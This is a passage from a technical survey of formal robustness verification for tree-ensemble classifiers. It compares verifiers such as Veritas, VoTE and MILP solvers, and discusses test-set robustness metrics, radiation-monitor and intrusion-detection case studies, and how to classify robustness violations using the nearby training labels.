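On a large model, the search may run out of time before it finds the exact worst case. But the most extreme score on the list is always a bound on what any input can achieve, and it tightens as the search goes on. Veritas also runs a version of the search that multiplies h by a factor below 1 to find concrete inputs early. This favours long combinations over short ones, so the search completes some of them sooner. They may not be the worst case, but each one corresponds to real inputs. When Veritas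 is looking for the highest sum, the scores give an upper bound and the best complete combination gives a lower bound. If the upper bound is negative, the input is robust. If the lower bound is positive, there is a counterexample. If zero lies between them, the question is still open, but the user can give the search more time.

The merging algorithm offers much less control over its running time. On ten inputs from covtype, a dataset of forest types, Devos and colleagues found that two rounds of merging took 0.43 seconds on average and three took 11 seconds. With four rounds, merging used up 8 gigabytes of memory before it returned any result. The exact MILP solver also produces upper and lower bounds as it runs, but they stay far apart until shortly before it finishes. Stopping each run once its bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes of the 114 hours the solver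 ran across all the experiments.

The main experiment measured r*. The table gives the average proved radius as a share of the exact r*, along with seconds per input:

| Dataset | Exact solver: seconds | Merging: share of r* | Merging: seconds | Veritas: share of r* | Veritas: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 37.3 | 56.9% | 2.88 | 99.2% | 0.505 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 | 86.8% | 0.253 | 90.8% | 6.47 |
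| HIGGS | 2,640 | 46.3% | 2.87 | 88.1% | 1.45 |
| ijcnn1 | 9.31 | 90% | 2.82 | 99.5% | 0.33 |
| MNIST | 30.2 | 83.5% | 4.26 | 85.5% | 2.21 |
| webspam | 36.2 | 68.5% | 1.17 | 94.7% | 1.34 |
| MNIST (2 or 6) | 0.66 | 91.7% | 0.071 | 95.1% | 1.6 |

Veritas proved a larger average radius than merging on all seven datasets and was faster on four. The improvement was greatest on HIGGS, covtype and webspam, where merging fell furthest short of r*. On MNIST, the two bounds were almost the same. On Fashion-MNIST, Veritas took about 25 times as long as merging for a gain of four percentage points.

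For the model that separates 2s from 6s, the exact solver was faster than Veritas even though the model has 1,000 trees. Devos and colleagues could not explain this, but they used a recent version of Gurobi and note that the MILP method now performs better than earlier papers suggested. Users have little reason to accept an approximate answer for a model like this one.

They did not compare Veritas with VoTE or Silva, because the published tests of those tools check only one small radius and do not estimate r*. A comparison would still be possible, because a user could run either tool repeatedly at different radii, as treeVerification does.

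Because Veritas solves a general optimisation problem, it can also answer questions that don't involve a test input. Devos and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a football shot becomes a goal, then used Veritas to find the most promising positions outside the penalty area. Some were directly in front of the goal, as expected, but others were next to the corner flags. The data contained only 11 shots from near the corners, and 8 of them were goals. The people who labelled the data had probably recorded kicks from there as passes unless they led to a goal or a save. A high accuracy score would not have revealed this flaw in the labels.

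### More than two classes

Many tools, including treeVerification, handle several classes by comparing two at a time. This answers ordinary robustness questions correctly. If any rival outscores the original class at some input in the neighbourhood, the prediction changes there, even if a third class scores highest. If no rival does, the test point is robust.

The method can fail when the question is whether the prediction can become one particular class. Someone altering a cheque, for instance, may want a 1 to be read as a 9 and gain nothing if it is read as a 4. The 9 must then outscore all the other digits at the same input. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) shows that it isn't enough for the 9 to outscore each of the others at some input, because those inputs may differ.

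Their example is a forest that predicts one of three classes from age, height and body mass index (BMI). The aim is to find an input that the forest assigns to class 0. Comparing class 0 with each of the others separately produces these two inputs:

| Input | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| age 32, height 175, BMI 20 | 15 | 6 | 18 | class 2 |
| age 32, height 201, BMI 20 | 16 | 20 | 8 | class 1 |

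Class 0 outscores class 1 at the first input and class 2 at the second, so both comparisons succeed. But the forest never predicts class 0, because it can outscore class 1 only at heights below 200 and class 2 only at heights of 200 or more.

The success of both comparisons doesn't prove that class 0 is impossible either. Devos and colleagues change a few leaf values so that both comparisons still succeed and the inputs they produce still fall in other classes. But in the new forest, an input with age 51, height 204 and BMI 20 has scores of 18, 17 and 13, so class 0 wins. The separate comparisons cannot distinguish between the two forests. They give a definite "no" only if there is a rival that class 0 never outscores, and a definite "yes" only if one of the inputs they produce belongs to class 0.

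The remedy is to search for the input that maximises a single quantity:

score of the target class − highest score among all other classes

The model predicts the target class exactly where this quantity is positive. Veritas can maximise it with the same kind of search and a new optimistic bound. For each partial combination, it assumes that the remaining trees give the target class their highest reachable values and every other class their lowest. It then subtracts the highest total among the other classes from the target's total. No input that fits the partial combination can exceed this bound, so the search still finds the exact answer if it finishes.

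Devos and colleagues tested both methods on about 136,000 targeted questions from seven datasets. On the six real datasets, separate comparisons failed to settle between 7% and 30% of the questions for boosted models and between 9% and 27% for forests. On a simple synthetic dataset with two features, they failed to settle 1.8% for boosted models and 5.3% for forests. These cases are inconclusive answers to targeted questions, although the paper describes them as incorrect results of robustness checking. They do not mean that up to 30% of ordinary robustness verdicts are wrong.

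The error rate depends on how a tool treats the inconclusive cases. If it reports that the target class is reachable whenever all the comparisons succeed, it is wrong only when no input reaches that class. This occurred for at most 16% of the questions for boosted models and 21% for forests, both on a dataset of letters with 26 classes. If the tool instead reports that the target is unreachable because none of the inputs it tried reached it, it would have missed real attacks in up to 14% of cases for boosted models and 11% for forests.

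The 1,260 MNIST searches that compared Veritas with merging have the same weakness. For each image, Devos and colleagues chose a target digit and looked for the smallest change that would make the model predict it. They reported the exact distance in 99% of the searches. But each search compared the target only with the original digit, so the model might assign the image it found to a third digit. The distance is then only a lower bound on the change needed to reach the target.

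Searching all classes together takes longer for boosted models, because the search has to include the trees of every class rather than just two. On MNIST, the combined search took 0.84 seconds per question on average, compared with less than 0.01 seconds for the separate comparisons. In a random forest, every tree contains scores for all the classes, so both methods search the same number of trees. On the letters dataset, the combined search was faster, at 0.02 seconds against 0.21. Devos and colleagues kept the models small to avoid time-outs, with at most 20 boosted trees per class or 40 trees in a forest.

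They write that they know of no earlier method that can reason about more than two classes at once. But VoTE calculates a range for every class, and after the last cut it has the exact score of every class for each box. With a suitable check on those scores, it could also answer targeted questions correctly.

### The tools side by side

The table lists the main verifiers covered so far. "Complete" assumes unlimited time and memory. The model sizes are the largest with reported results, but they can't be used to rank the tools, because the radius, the number of features and the training method all affect the difficulty. Work on other questions has handled larger models. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) cites a method that combines MILP and SMT and handles 800 trees. The method checks sensitivity, meaning whether changing only a chosen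 set of features can change the prediction somewhere in the input space.

| Tool | Method | Complete? | Counterexample? | Distances | Classes | Model size reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantchelian and colleagues | MILP | yes | yes | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | two, or several in pairs | 1,000 trees |
| VeriGB | SMT | yes | yes | L∞ and other linear limits | several, one search per rival | 500 trees, with 16% time-outs |
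| Devos and colleagues, 2020 | SMT | yes | yes | L∞, L1 or both | several | 50 trees on MNIST |
| Tree Ensemble Accreditor | SAT | yes, for forests with equal votes | yes | a limit for each feature | several | 25 trees of depth 20 |
| Calzavara and colleagues | attacks on single trees, then combined | only for large-spread models | yes, by combining the attacks | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | two | 101 trees |
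| treeVerification | merged leaf boxes | only if it merges all the trees | only if it merges all the trees | L∞, with an extension to L0, L1 and L2 | several, in pairs | 1,000 trees |
| VoTE | cutting boxes | yes | yes, a whole box | L∞ | several, all at once | 100 boosted trees of depth 10, or 300 of depth 5 with changes only in a small window |
| Silva | cutting boxes | yes | yes, a whole box | L∞ | several, all at once | 150 boosted trees of depth 10, with some time-outs |
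| Veritas | best-first search | yes | yes, often before the search ends | L∞, plus rules on the input | several, in pairs or (since 2024) all at once | 1,000 trees |

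## What runs on labelled test sets find

A verifier checks one input at a time. Running it on a whole test set shows what share of the inputs are locally robust at a given radius. The labels also show which of those robust inputs the ensemble classifies correctly.

### Four outcomes

Ranzato and Zanella ask two questions about each test input: is the prediction correct, and is it constant throughout the neighbourhood? The answers give four outcomes:

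| | Constant | Not constant |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | robust | fragile |
| **Wrong** | vulnerable | broken |

For a test set T, the share of each outcome is a simple count:

- robustness = |{x in T : correct and constant}| / |T|
- fragility = |{x in T : correct and not constant}| / |T|
- vulnerability = |{x in T : wrong and constant}| / |T|
- breakage = |{x in T : wrong and not constant}| / |T|

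The four shares add up to 1. Robustness plus fragility equals ordinary accuracy, and robustness plus vulnerability equals the share of inputs with a constant prediction. Robustness equals verified accuracy if the verifier settles every case.

Five invented applicants to the three-tree credit model, with ε = 0.3, cover all four outcomes:

| Applicant | Model's decision | Right decision | Within ε = 0.3 | Outcome |
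|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | approve | approve | constant | robust |
| (3, 3) | refuse | refuse | constant | robust |
| (5.2, 5) | approve | approve | changes | fragile |
| (5.6, 3.5) | refuse | approve | constant | vulnerable |
| (5.6, 5) | refuse | approve | changes | broken |

The model classifies 60% of the applicants correctly, and its decision is constant for 60%, but only 40% get a decision that is both correct and constant.

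The fourth applicant deserved approval, but the model refuses them and everyone whose figures are within 0.8 of theirs. Local robustness here only makes the mistake consistent. Measuring the applicant's figures again would not change the decision, and a search for nearby violations would find none. The term "vulnerable" is slightly misleading for such cases, because a small change to the figures cannot correct the mistake.

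A violation around a misclassified test point gives at least some warning. With two classes, it means that some nearby input gets the correct label, but with ten digits the prediction may only change from one wrong digit to another.

### Digits and motor sensors

Ranzato and Zanella computed the four shares for random forests on the 10,000 MNIST test images, allowing each pixel to change by one brightness step. All figures are percentages of the test set. The last row has a margin because Silva could not reach a result for some images within one second.

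| Forest | Accuracy | Robust | Fragile | Vulnerable | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trees, depth 5 | 76.1 | 18.0 | 58.1 | 2.2 | 21.7 |
| 5 trees, depth 25 | 91.3 | 27.9 | 63.5 | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| 25 trees, depth 25 | 96.2 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| 25 trees, depth 50 | 96.2 | 36.2 | 60.0 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| 50 trees, depth 25 | 96.5 | 43.0 ± 1.5 | 53.5 ± 1.5 | 0.1 | 3.4 |

In every forest, more than half the images are fragile to a change of one brightness step, which nobody could see. Forests with similar accuracy can also differ in robustness. With 25 trees, depths of 25 and 50 give the same accuracy, but the shallower forest is robust on 3 percentage points more of the images. The rule for choosing splits makes a larger difference. With 25 trees of depth 25, the prediction is constant for 39.4% of the images when training uses entropy to choose splits, and for 31.8% when it uses the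 Gini index, another measure of how mixed the classes are. The accuracies of these two forests differ by only 0.1 percentage points.

Once a model is in use, a verifier can still show whether a prediction is constant, but without labels it cannot distinguish robust cases from vulnerable ones. The test-set shares indicate how often a constant prediction is correct. For the forest with 25 trees of depth 25, 99.7% of the constant predictions were correct, compared with 94% of the others. For the smallest forest, the figures were 89% and 73%. A proof that a prediction is constant is therefore some evidence that it is correct, but the strength of that evidence depends on the model.

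Ranzato and Zanella also tested models on Sensorless, a motor-sensor dataset with 11 classes, letting each feature change by up to 1% of its range. A forest of 20 trees of depth 15 classified 99.9% of the test inputs correctly, but 79.5% were fragile and 20.3% were robust. Reducing the depth to 5 raised the robust share to 27.7%, but accuracy fell to 89.8% and 10% of the inputs were broken.

They conclude that forests are more accurate and more stable than boosted models on this dataset, but their figures only partly support this. The forest they prefer, with 35 trees of depth 10, has an accuracy of 99.7% and is robust on 26.2% of the inputs. One of the boosted models they prefer, with 20 trees of depth 6, is less accurate, at 98.5%, but is robust on 29.0%. On MNIST, a boosted model with 75 trees of depth 10 was robust on 93.4% of the inputs, far more than the 30.2% for a forest with 50 trees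 of the same depth. Results on one dataset are therefore not enough to choose between the two kinds of ensemble.

For someone choosing a model, a large share of fragile cases suggests that robust training or more precise measurement could help, because the model already gets these cases right. Broken cases are errors that a reviewer could notice by finding a nearby violation. Vulnerable cases are harder to deal with because they need better features, more data or corrected labels, and searching around the input will not reveal them.

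### Choosing a radiation-safety model

Monitors at US ports of entry scan vehicles for dangerous radioactive material. Many harmless goods are also slightly radioactive and set off the monitors, so a model helps decide which vehicles need a manual inspection. Gisolfi used the Tree Ensemble Accreditor to check such models on more than 100,000 test records.

The first experiment varied the radius. Each feature could move by a given multiple of its own standard deviation:

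| Radius, in standard deviations | Records with a constant prediction |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.4% |
| 0.0022 | 95.5% |
| 0.0046 | 36.2% |
| 0.01 | 22.3% |
| 0.1 | 6.1% |
| 1 | 0.15% |

Roughly doubling the radius from 0.0022 to 0.0046 cut the share of test points found robust from 95.5% to 36.2%. The same model could appear very robust or very fragile, depending on which radius its developer reports. A single percentage is useful only if the radius matches a real change in the inputs, such as sensor error.

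The second experiment tested a requirement from the field that the type of vehicle should not affect whether the model detects a dangerous source. Gisolfi let about ten vehicle features vary by up to three standard deviations and held everything else fixed. Six candidate models had accuracies between 98.6% and 98.7%. Three of them (M1, M3 and M5) passed on every test record, and the other three failed on between 0.002% and 0.044%.

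In one of the failures, the model correctly classified a vehicle as dangerous, but would have classified it as safe if it had been slightly smaller and carried slightly less. The sizes that produced the wrong answer spanned only 5.6 units, while the search allowed a change of 432 units in either direction, so random sampling could easily have missed them. Gisolfi writes that the three passing models will never downgrade a risk because of vehicle features alone, but the proofs cover only the tested records and changes of up to three standard deviations.

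Gisolfi then looked for a model that is robust only when its predictions are correct. For each model, the Accreditor took 1,000 records of each type (correct alarms, missed threats, false alarms and correct all-clears), repeating records if there were too few, and searched for the largest radius around each one with no counterexample. The table gives the percentage of each type whose prediction stays the same when every feature can move by up to one interquartile range, the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles. The alarm threshold is set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

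| Model | Vehicle test | Correct alarms | Missed threats | False alarms | Correct all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | failed | 50.2 | 10.8 | 7.4 | 58.0 |
| M1 | passed | 1.6 | 26.4 | 1.0 | 79.8 |
| M2 | failed | 53.8 | 21.2 | 8.4 | 70.8 |
| M3 | passed | 1.8 | 27.4 | 2.6 | 82.4 |
| M4 | failed | 2.0 | 16.4 | 12.0 | 63.0 |
| M5 | passed | 34.6 | 28.8 | 19.0 | 81.0 |

M0 and M2 do best by this standard, but both failed the vehicle test. M1 and M3 passed it, but small changes could cancel almost all of their correct alarms. M5 may be the best compromise. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 54.2% of its correct alarms were robust, slightly more than for M0. But moving the alarm threshold changes the model's decisions, so a developer would have to repeat the vehicle test at the new threshold.

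The missed threats, dangerous vehicles that a model classified as safe, matter most for safety. In every model, between 67% and 72% of them kept the same wrong prediction under all changes of up to a quarter of the interquartile range. Ranzato and Zanella call these cases vulnerable. Such cases were rare on MNIST, so developers cannot assume that a small change to a misclassified input will usually change the prediction.

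To be useful in practice, Gisolfi's preference for fragile errors also requires operators to scan the vehicle again or run the verifier on each new record. Otherwise, a missed threat that a small change would have revealed is just as dangerous as any other.

### Rotation, scaling and lighting

A slight camera tilt changes some pixels a lot and others not at all, so a single radius for all pixels describes the change poorly. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2023), in *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations*, instead give VoTE a separate range for each pixel. They rotate or scale the image in small steps and record the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes. They widen this range to allow for changes in lighting. For example, if a pixel takes the values 6, 2, 3, 1 and 4 during a rotation, its range is 1 to 6. Allowing for one step darker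 or brighter makes it 0 to 7.

For handwritten digits, they allowed rotations of up to 10 degrees and small changes in brightness. They had also doubled the training set by adding randomly rotated images, a standard technique called data augmentation, which should help a model cope with rotation. The boosted models of depth 5 gave these results, in percentages of 10,000 test images:

| Trees | Accuracy | Robust | Fragile | Broken |
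|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.6 | 40.9 | 38.7 | 20.4 |
| 10 | 87.2 | 31.0 | 56.2 | 12.8 |
| 20 | 91.6 | 20.2 | 71.4 | 8.4 |

Adding trees improved accuracy but halved robustness. A forest with 20 trees of the same depth was robust on 1.4% of the images. For handwritten letters that could shrink or grow by 10%, the largest boosted model was 71.6% accurate and was robust on 0.1% of the letters.

These figures probably exaggerate the danger from real rotations. VoTE searches a box in which each pixel can take any value in its range, independently of the others. The box therefore includes images that no rotation produces, such as one in which a pixel looks as it would at 2 degrees and its neighbour as it would at 9 degrees. A proof of robustness covers the rotations used to compute the ranges, but a counterexample may not correspond to any real rotation.

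Data augmentation did not make these models provably stable. The study does not show whether augmentation helped, because Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani report no results for models trained without it.

### Failed attacks and small samples

Some studies use an attack instead of a verifier and count every input on which the attack fails as robust, which can greatly overstate robustness. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* tested two attacks against a boosted model for detecting phishing websites. It measured the model's accuracy under attack on 300 test examples, averaged over radii from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. The model scored 0.98, about the same as its ordinary accuracy, under an attack that estimates gradients from small changes to the input, but only 0.36 under a random search. The first attack fails because a tree ensemble has no useful gradient to follow. Such scores are comparable only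 if they use the same largest radius.

A verifier avoids the first problem, but its counts still depend on which inputs happen to be in the test set. If a random sample of n inputs gives a robust share p, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error for a share of about 40% is 1 percentage point with 10,000 inputs and 5.5 points with 300, so differences of two or three points between models mean little on a small test set.

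Even if no violation turns up in n random inputs, the true share of inputs with a violation could be as high as about 3/n, at the same level of confidence. For the three models that passed the vehicle test, this is about 3 in 100,000. That is an impressive result for ordinary traffic, as long as future vehicles resemble the tested ones, but it is much less reassuring against a smuggler who can search for the inputs with violations.

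### Violations in the same few features

Percentages don't show whether the violations keep involving the same features. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* used an exact solver to generate 10,000 counterexamples for each of the MNIST and webspam datasets. Fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the counterexamples, and many features never changed.

The solver returns only one counterexample per input, and another method might have changed different features. A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it restricted the search to the features changed most often in earlier counterexamples, on average 17% of the total. Across ten datasets with boosted models, random forests and robustly trained forests, the search still found a counterexample for about 90% of the inputs that had one.

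A developer could use this to decide which sensors to improve or which fields of a form to check more carefully. But protecting those features would not necessarily remove 90% of the violations. Changes to the common features are usually enough to cause a violation, but changes to other features might cause one in the same cases. Proving robustness also requires searching all the features, as the remaining 10% of violations show.

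### Ranges that contain every violation

Another approach maps the regions where a model misbehaves, so that a filter can catch inputs from them before they reach the model. Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019) do this without a test set in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model...*. The user states a property that the model should satisfy everywhere, and an SMT solver looks for inputs that violate it.

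When the solver finds a violating input, the method builds a box around it:

1. Extend the box by a small step along one feature, up or down.
2. Ask the solver whether the added slice contains a violating input. If so, keep the slice.
3. Repeat for all features in both directions until no new slice contains a violation.
4. Exclude the finished box and search the rest of the input space for another violating input. Stop when there are none.

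Every violating input then lies in one of the boxes, but the boxes also contain inputs that cause no violation. Suppose the credit model should approve everyone with x2 above 4.3. The violations occur where x1 is above 5.4 and at most 5.8. A box that starts at x1 = 5.5 and grows in steps of 0.5 covers the range from 5 to 6, although the violations fill only 40% of it. Sato and colleagues therefore cut large boxes into pieces and discard any piece in which the solver finds no violation.

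The method was tested on a house-price model with 100 trees of depth 3 and seven features. One property required the predicted price of any house with at least 7,000 square feet of living space to be at least $500,000. The model violated it, and mapping the violations took 18 minutes and 822 solver calls. Cutting up the box reduced its volume by about a quarter. The model also predicted prices below $50,000 for some inputs. The solver proved in under two seconds that no prediction reached $10 million.

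The method does not scale well. With trees of depth 4, mapping the first property took 4.7 hours, and with depth 5 it exceeded the 24-hour limit. Sato and colleagues consider it practical for fewer than about 200 trees with a depth below 5. Larger steps save time but produce coarser boxes. With 180 trees, one increase in step size cut the time for the $50,000 property from 23 hours to 8 but nearly tripled the total volume of the boxes. A filter built from the coarser boxes would reject many more inputs that the model handles correctly.

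### Flagging traffic near known violations

A failing box from VoTE contains only counterexamples, so it is more precise than one of Sato and colleagues' ranges. In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani use these boxes to detect attackers who alter their traffic to get past a tree ensemble. Their system, Iceman, first runs VoTE around every correctly classified record in the training and validation data. VoTE normally stops at the first failing box, but here it continues until it has collected them all.

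When a new record arrives, the ensemble classifies it as usual. If the prediction is "benign", Iceman compares the record with the failing boxes around known attacks, where the model wrongly predicts "benign". If the prediction is "attack", it uses the boxes around benign records. A record that is close enough to the boxes counts as suspicious, which gives four alert labels:

| Model's prediction | Suspicious? | Label | Priority |
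|---|---|---|---|
| attack | no | likely true positive | high |
| benign | yes | likely false negative (an evasion) | high |
| attack | yes | likely false positive | lower |
| benign | no | likely true negative | no alert |

The comparison gives more weight to the features that matter most to the model. It is less exact than the boxes themselves because Iceman stores the intervals for each feature separately, without recording which intervals belong together. For example, if one failing box covers durations of 1 to 2 seconds and sizes of 10 to 20 kilobytes, and another covers 5 to 6 seconds and 50 to 60 kilobytes, a record of 1.5 seconds and 55 kilobytes matches on both features but lies in neither box.

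Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested Iceman on two datasets of network traffic and two of messages inside cars. Each test used equal numbers of altered and ordinary records. They compared it with OC-Score, which checks whether a record reaches an unusual combination of leaves, and GROOT, which trains the trees to be robust in the first place. The table shows the percentage of records that each method classified correctly:

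| Dataset | Model | Iceman | OC-Score | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APA-DDoS, network attacks | boosted, 50 trees | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| CIC-IoT-2023, connected devices | boosted, 25 trees | 98 | 97 | 85 |
| HCRL, 2010 Hyundai Sonata | forest, 50 trees | 99 | 98 | 88 |
| CIC-IoV-2024, 2019 Ford | forest, 25 trees | 100 | 56 | 74 |

Iceman was 5 to 115 times faster than OC-Score at classifying a record. GROOT was also fast because it only has to run a forest. Collecting the boxes for Iceman took between 33 minutes and about two and a half hours per dataset, but this happens only once for each trained model.

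Iceman also correctly relabelled every false alarm in the three case studies that had any, between 7,552 and 11,520 in each. In two of these, the original model had a near-zero false-alarm rate on unaltered test data, so almost all the false alarms must have come from benign records that the researchers had altered. The result is therefore weak evidence that Iceman would reduce the ordinary false alarms that overwhelm security staff.

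The detection rates may also be optimistic. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tuned the threshold for "close enough" separately for each dataset to maximise performance, and do not describe a separate set of records for this tuning. They generated the altered records with VoTE and Veritas at radii between 0.0001 and 0.005 of a feature's range. An attacker who can make larger changes may produce records far from any stored box.

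## Sorting violations by the training data nearby

The label of a test input shows whether the model's prediction there is correct, but not whether there is a good reason for it to change nearby. Two applicants with almost the same figures may have had different outcomes, in which case an accurate model has to separate them. Chandra and colleagues therefore sort violations by the labels of the training inputs in the same neighbourhood. On some datasets, nearly all the violations they found lie where training labels disagree, and on others very few do. But several of their counts are hard to reconcile with other researchers' measurements on the same data.

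### Three kinds of violation

For each violation, Chandra and colleagues compare the labels of all training inputs within ε of the test input:

- The violation is anticipated if at least two of these training inputs have different labels.
- It is unanticipated if there are at least two and they all have the same label.
- It is inconclusive if there are fewer than two, so that there is no pair to compare.

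The three-tree credit model approves p = (5, 5) but refuses applicants with x1 above 5.4 and at most 5.8, so it has a violation at p for ε = 1. The training data decide which kind it is:

| Training inputs in the neighbourhood | Kind of violation |
|---|---|
| (4.7, 5.2) approved, (5.6, 5.1) refused | anticipated |
| (4.7, 5.2) approved, (5.9, 4.8) approved | unanticipated |
| (4.7, 5.2) approved | inconclusive |

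In the first row, a model that classifies both training inputs correctly must give two different predictions within the neighbourhood, so it cannot be locally robust at p. Removing the violation requires misclassifying one of the two inputs. In the second row, no training input in the neighbourhood supports a refusal.

The kind of violation also depends on the radius. With ε = 0.5, the neighbourhood in the first row no longer includes the refused applicant at x1 = 5.6. The model still predicts refusal at (5.45, 5), so the violation remains, but it is now inconclusive. As ε grows, the neighbourhood can only gain training inputs, so a violation can change from inconclusive to unanticipated to anticipated, but not in the reverse order.

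The scheme uses the labels in the whole neighbourhood, regardless of where the counterexample is. Suppose the training inputs near p are (4.7, 5.2), approved, and (4.6, 4.1), refused. The violation at p counts as anticipated because the labels differ. The refused applicant's low x2 is a good reason to refuse people with x2 below 4.3, but not someone at (5.5, 5), so an anticipated violation can still be anomalous.

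An unanticipated violation can also be harmless. Suppose the neighbourhood of the test input (4.5, 4.5) with ε = 0.3 contains two approved training inputs, (4.4, 4.7) and (4.6, 4.6), and the nearest refused one, (4.5, 4.1), lies just outside. The model starts refusing at x2 = 4.3, which is a sensible boundary between 4.1 and 4.6. The violation is unanticipated only because the neighbourhood is too small to include the refused input.

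### What one wrong label does

The scheme assumes that the training labels contain no outliers, and one mislabelled record can break it. If someone recorded the approved applicant at (5.9, 4.8) as refused, the unanticipated violation in the table would become anticipated, and an unsupported refusal would look like a natural boundary. The mislabelled record would also affect every other test input within ε of it.

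Dense neighbourhoods are the most exposed. Suppose k training inputs in a neighbourhood should all have the same label, and each label is wrong with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least two labels differ is

1 − (1 − q)^k − q^k

With 1% of labels wrong, the chance of at least one error is 2% among two training inputs, 10% among ten and 63% among a hundred. One error can create a false disagreement between labels. Errors can also hide a real disagreement, but only if every record of the rarer label in the neighbourhood is wrong. Label errors therefore mostly make violations look more natural than they are. Requiring at least two records of each label before calling a violation anticipated would protect against a single error, but would miss some real boundaries.

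Even well-curated datasets contain such records. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found one duplicated image with conflicting labels among the 73,257 training images of SVHN, a collection of house numbers, and three such pairs in a subset of ImageNet. Business or medical records are unlikely to be as clean.

### Violations that no model can avoid

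Disagreement in the data also limits how robust any model can be. Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, consider two records with different labels whose neighbourhoods overlap. A model can give each input in the overlap only one label, so it must be wrong somewhere in at least one of the neighbourhoods. Under L∞, two neighbourhoods overlap when the records are at most 2ε apart. Any two training inputs in the same neighbourhood are that close, so every anticipated violation contains such a conflict.

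Counting the conflicts would exaggerate the damage. If one refused applicant is close to three approved ones, there are three conflicts, but a model that gives up on the refused applicant can get the other three right. Vos and Verwer therefore look for the largest set of conflicting pairs in which no record appears twice, called a maximum matching. Each pair in it costs at least one record. With n records, two classes and M pairs in the matching, no model of any kind can be both correct and locally robust on more than

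(n − M) / n

of the records. In the example with four applicants M is 1, so the limit is 75%.

The limit varies greatly between datasets. At ε = 0.1, with features scaled to run from 0 to 1, it stays at 100% for cylinder-bands, whose classes are far apart. On the blood-transfusion data, no model can do better at the same radius than one that always predicts the more common class. Vos and Verwer criticise earlier studies, including their own, for choosing radii arbitrarily. They choose radii large enough for the attacker to have an effect but small enough that the best possible model is not trivial. Anyone who plans to count violations could compute the limit first, since it needs only the data, not a trained model.

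### The counts for ten models

Chandra and colleagues applied their scheme to ten boosted models from Chen and colleagues, one with ordinary and one with robust training for each of five datasets. They sampled 100 test points per feature and ran treeVerification on each. For the robust ijcnn1 model, which has 22 features, this meant 2,200 points. Of its 258 violations, 35 were anticipated, 137 unanticipated and 86 inconclusive. The full results are:

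| Dataset | Training | ε | Violations | Anticipated | Unanticipated | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | robust | 0.278 | 200 | 190 | 10 | 0 |
| breast-cancer | ordinary | 0.067 | 120 | 104 | 16 | 0 |
| diabetes | robust | 0.036 | 392 | 389 | 2 | 1 |
| diabetes | ordinary | 0.004 | 352 | 349 | 2 | 1 |
| ijcnn1 | robust | 0.004 | 258 | 35 | 137 | 86 |
| ijcnn1 | ordinary | 0.004 | 396 | 133 | 217 | 46 |
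| webspam | robust | 0.004 | 461 | 0 | 333 | 128 |
| webspam | ordinary | 0.004 | 125 | 10 | 96 | 19 |
| MNIST (2 or 6) | robust | 0.004 | 784 | 784 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST (2 or 6) | ordinary | 0.004 | 2,352 | 2,341 | 11 | 0 |

On breast-cancer, diabetes and the digits, 4,157 of 4,200 violations (99%) are anticipated. On ijcnn1 and webspam, only 178 of 1,240 (14%) are anticipated, while 63% are unanticipated and 23% are inconclusive.

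Chandra and colleagues conclude that counting robustness violations would greatly overstate the number of anomalies, so they argue for searching instead for glitches, which also require the prediction to change back. The principle is sound. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* notes that a boundary that depends on a continuous attribute always produces some counterexamples.

The size of the overstatement depends almost entirely on the dataset. Over all ten models, 80% of the violations are anticipated, but more than half of all violations come from the two digit models. Without them, the anticipated share falls to 53%. For the ijcnn1 and webspam models, the scheme gives little reason to dismiss most of the violations. It does not show that they are anomalies either, because unanticipated violations include harmless boundaries and inconclusive ones have too little data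 nearby to tell.

### Digits that would have to be almost identical

The digit counts make up much of the total, and their radius of 0.004 is about one brightness step out of 255. For a violation to be anticipated, a training image of a 2 and a training image of a 6 must both lie within one step of the same test image in every pixel. The two training images could then differ by at most two steps in any pixel, and nobody could tell them apart by eye.

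For each image, Yang and colleagues found the nearest training image with a different label and recorded the L∞ distance between the two. The table shows the smallest of these distances for each dataset, next to the radius that researchers typically use to test models on it. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Typical ε |
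|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The distance of 0.094 for SVHN leaves out three problem images, including the duplicates.

Every MNIST test image is at least 0.812 away from every training image of a different digit. The neighbourhoods in the experiment have a radius of about 1/200 of that distance, so none of them can contain a training image of a different digit. On these measurements, the two digit models should have no anticipated violations, but Chandra and colleagues report 784 and 2,341.

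The two studies might measure distance slightly differently. Chandra and colleagues list 369 and 357 features for the digit models, fewer than half of the 784 pixels, and two images can be closer on a subset of the pixels than on all of them. But Chen and colleagues report that these models classify 99.7% and 99.8% of the test images correctly. If thousands of 2s each nearly matched a 6 on every pixel the models use, the models probably could not tell the two digits apart so well. It remains unclear why so many violations count as anticipated.

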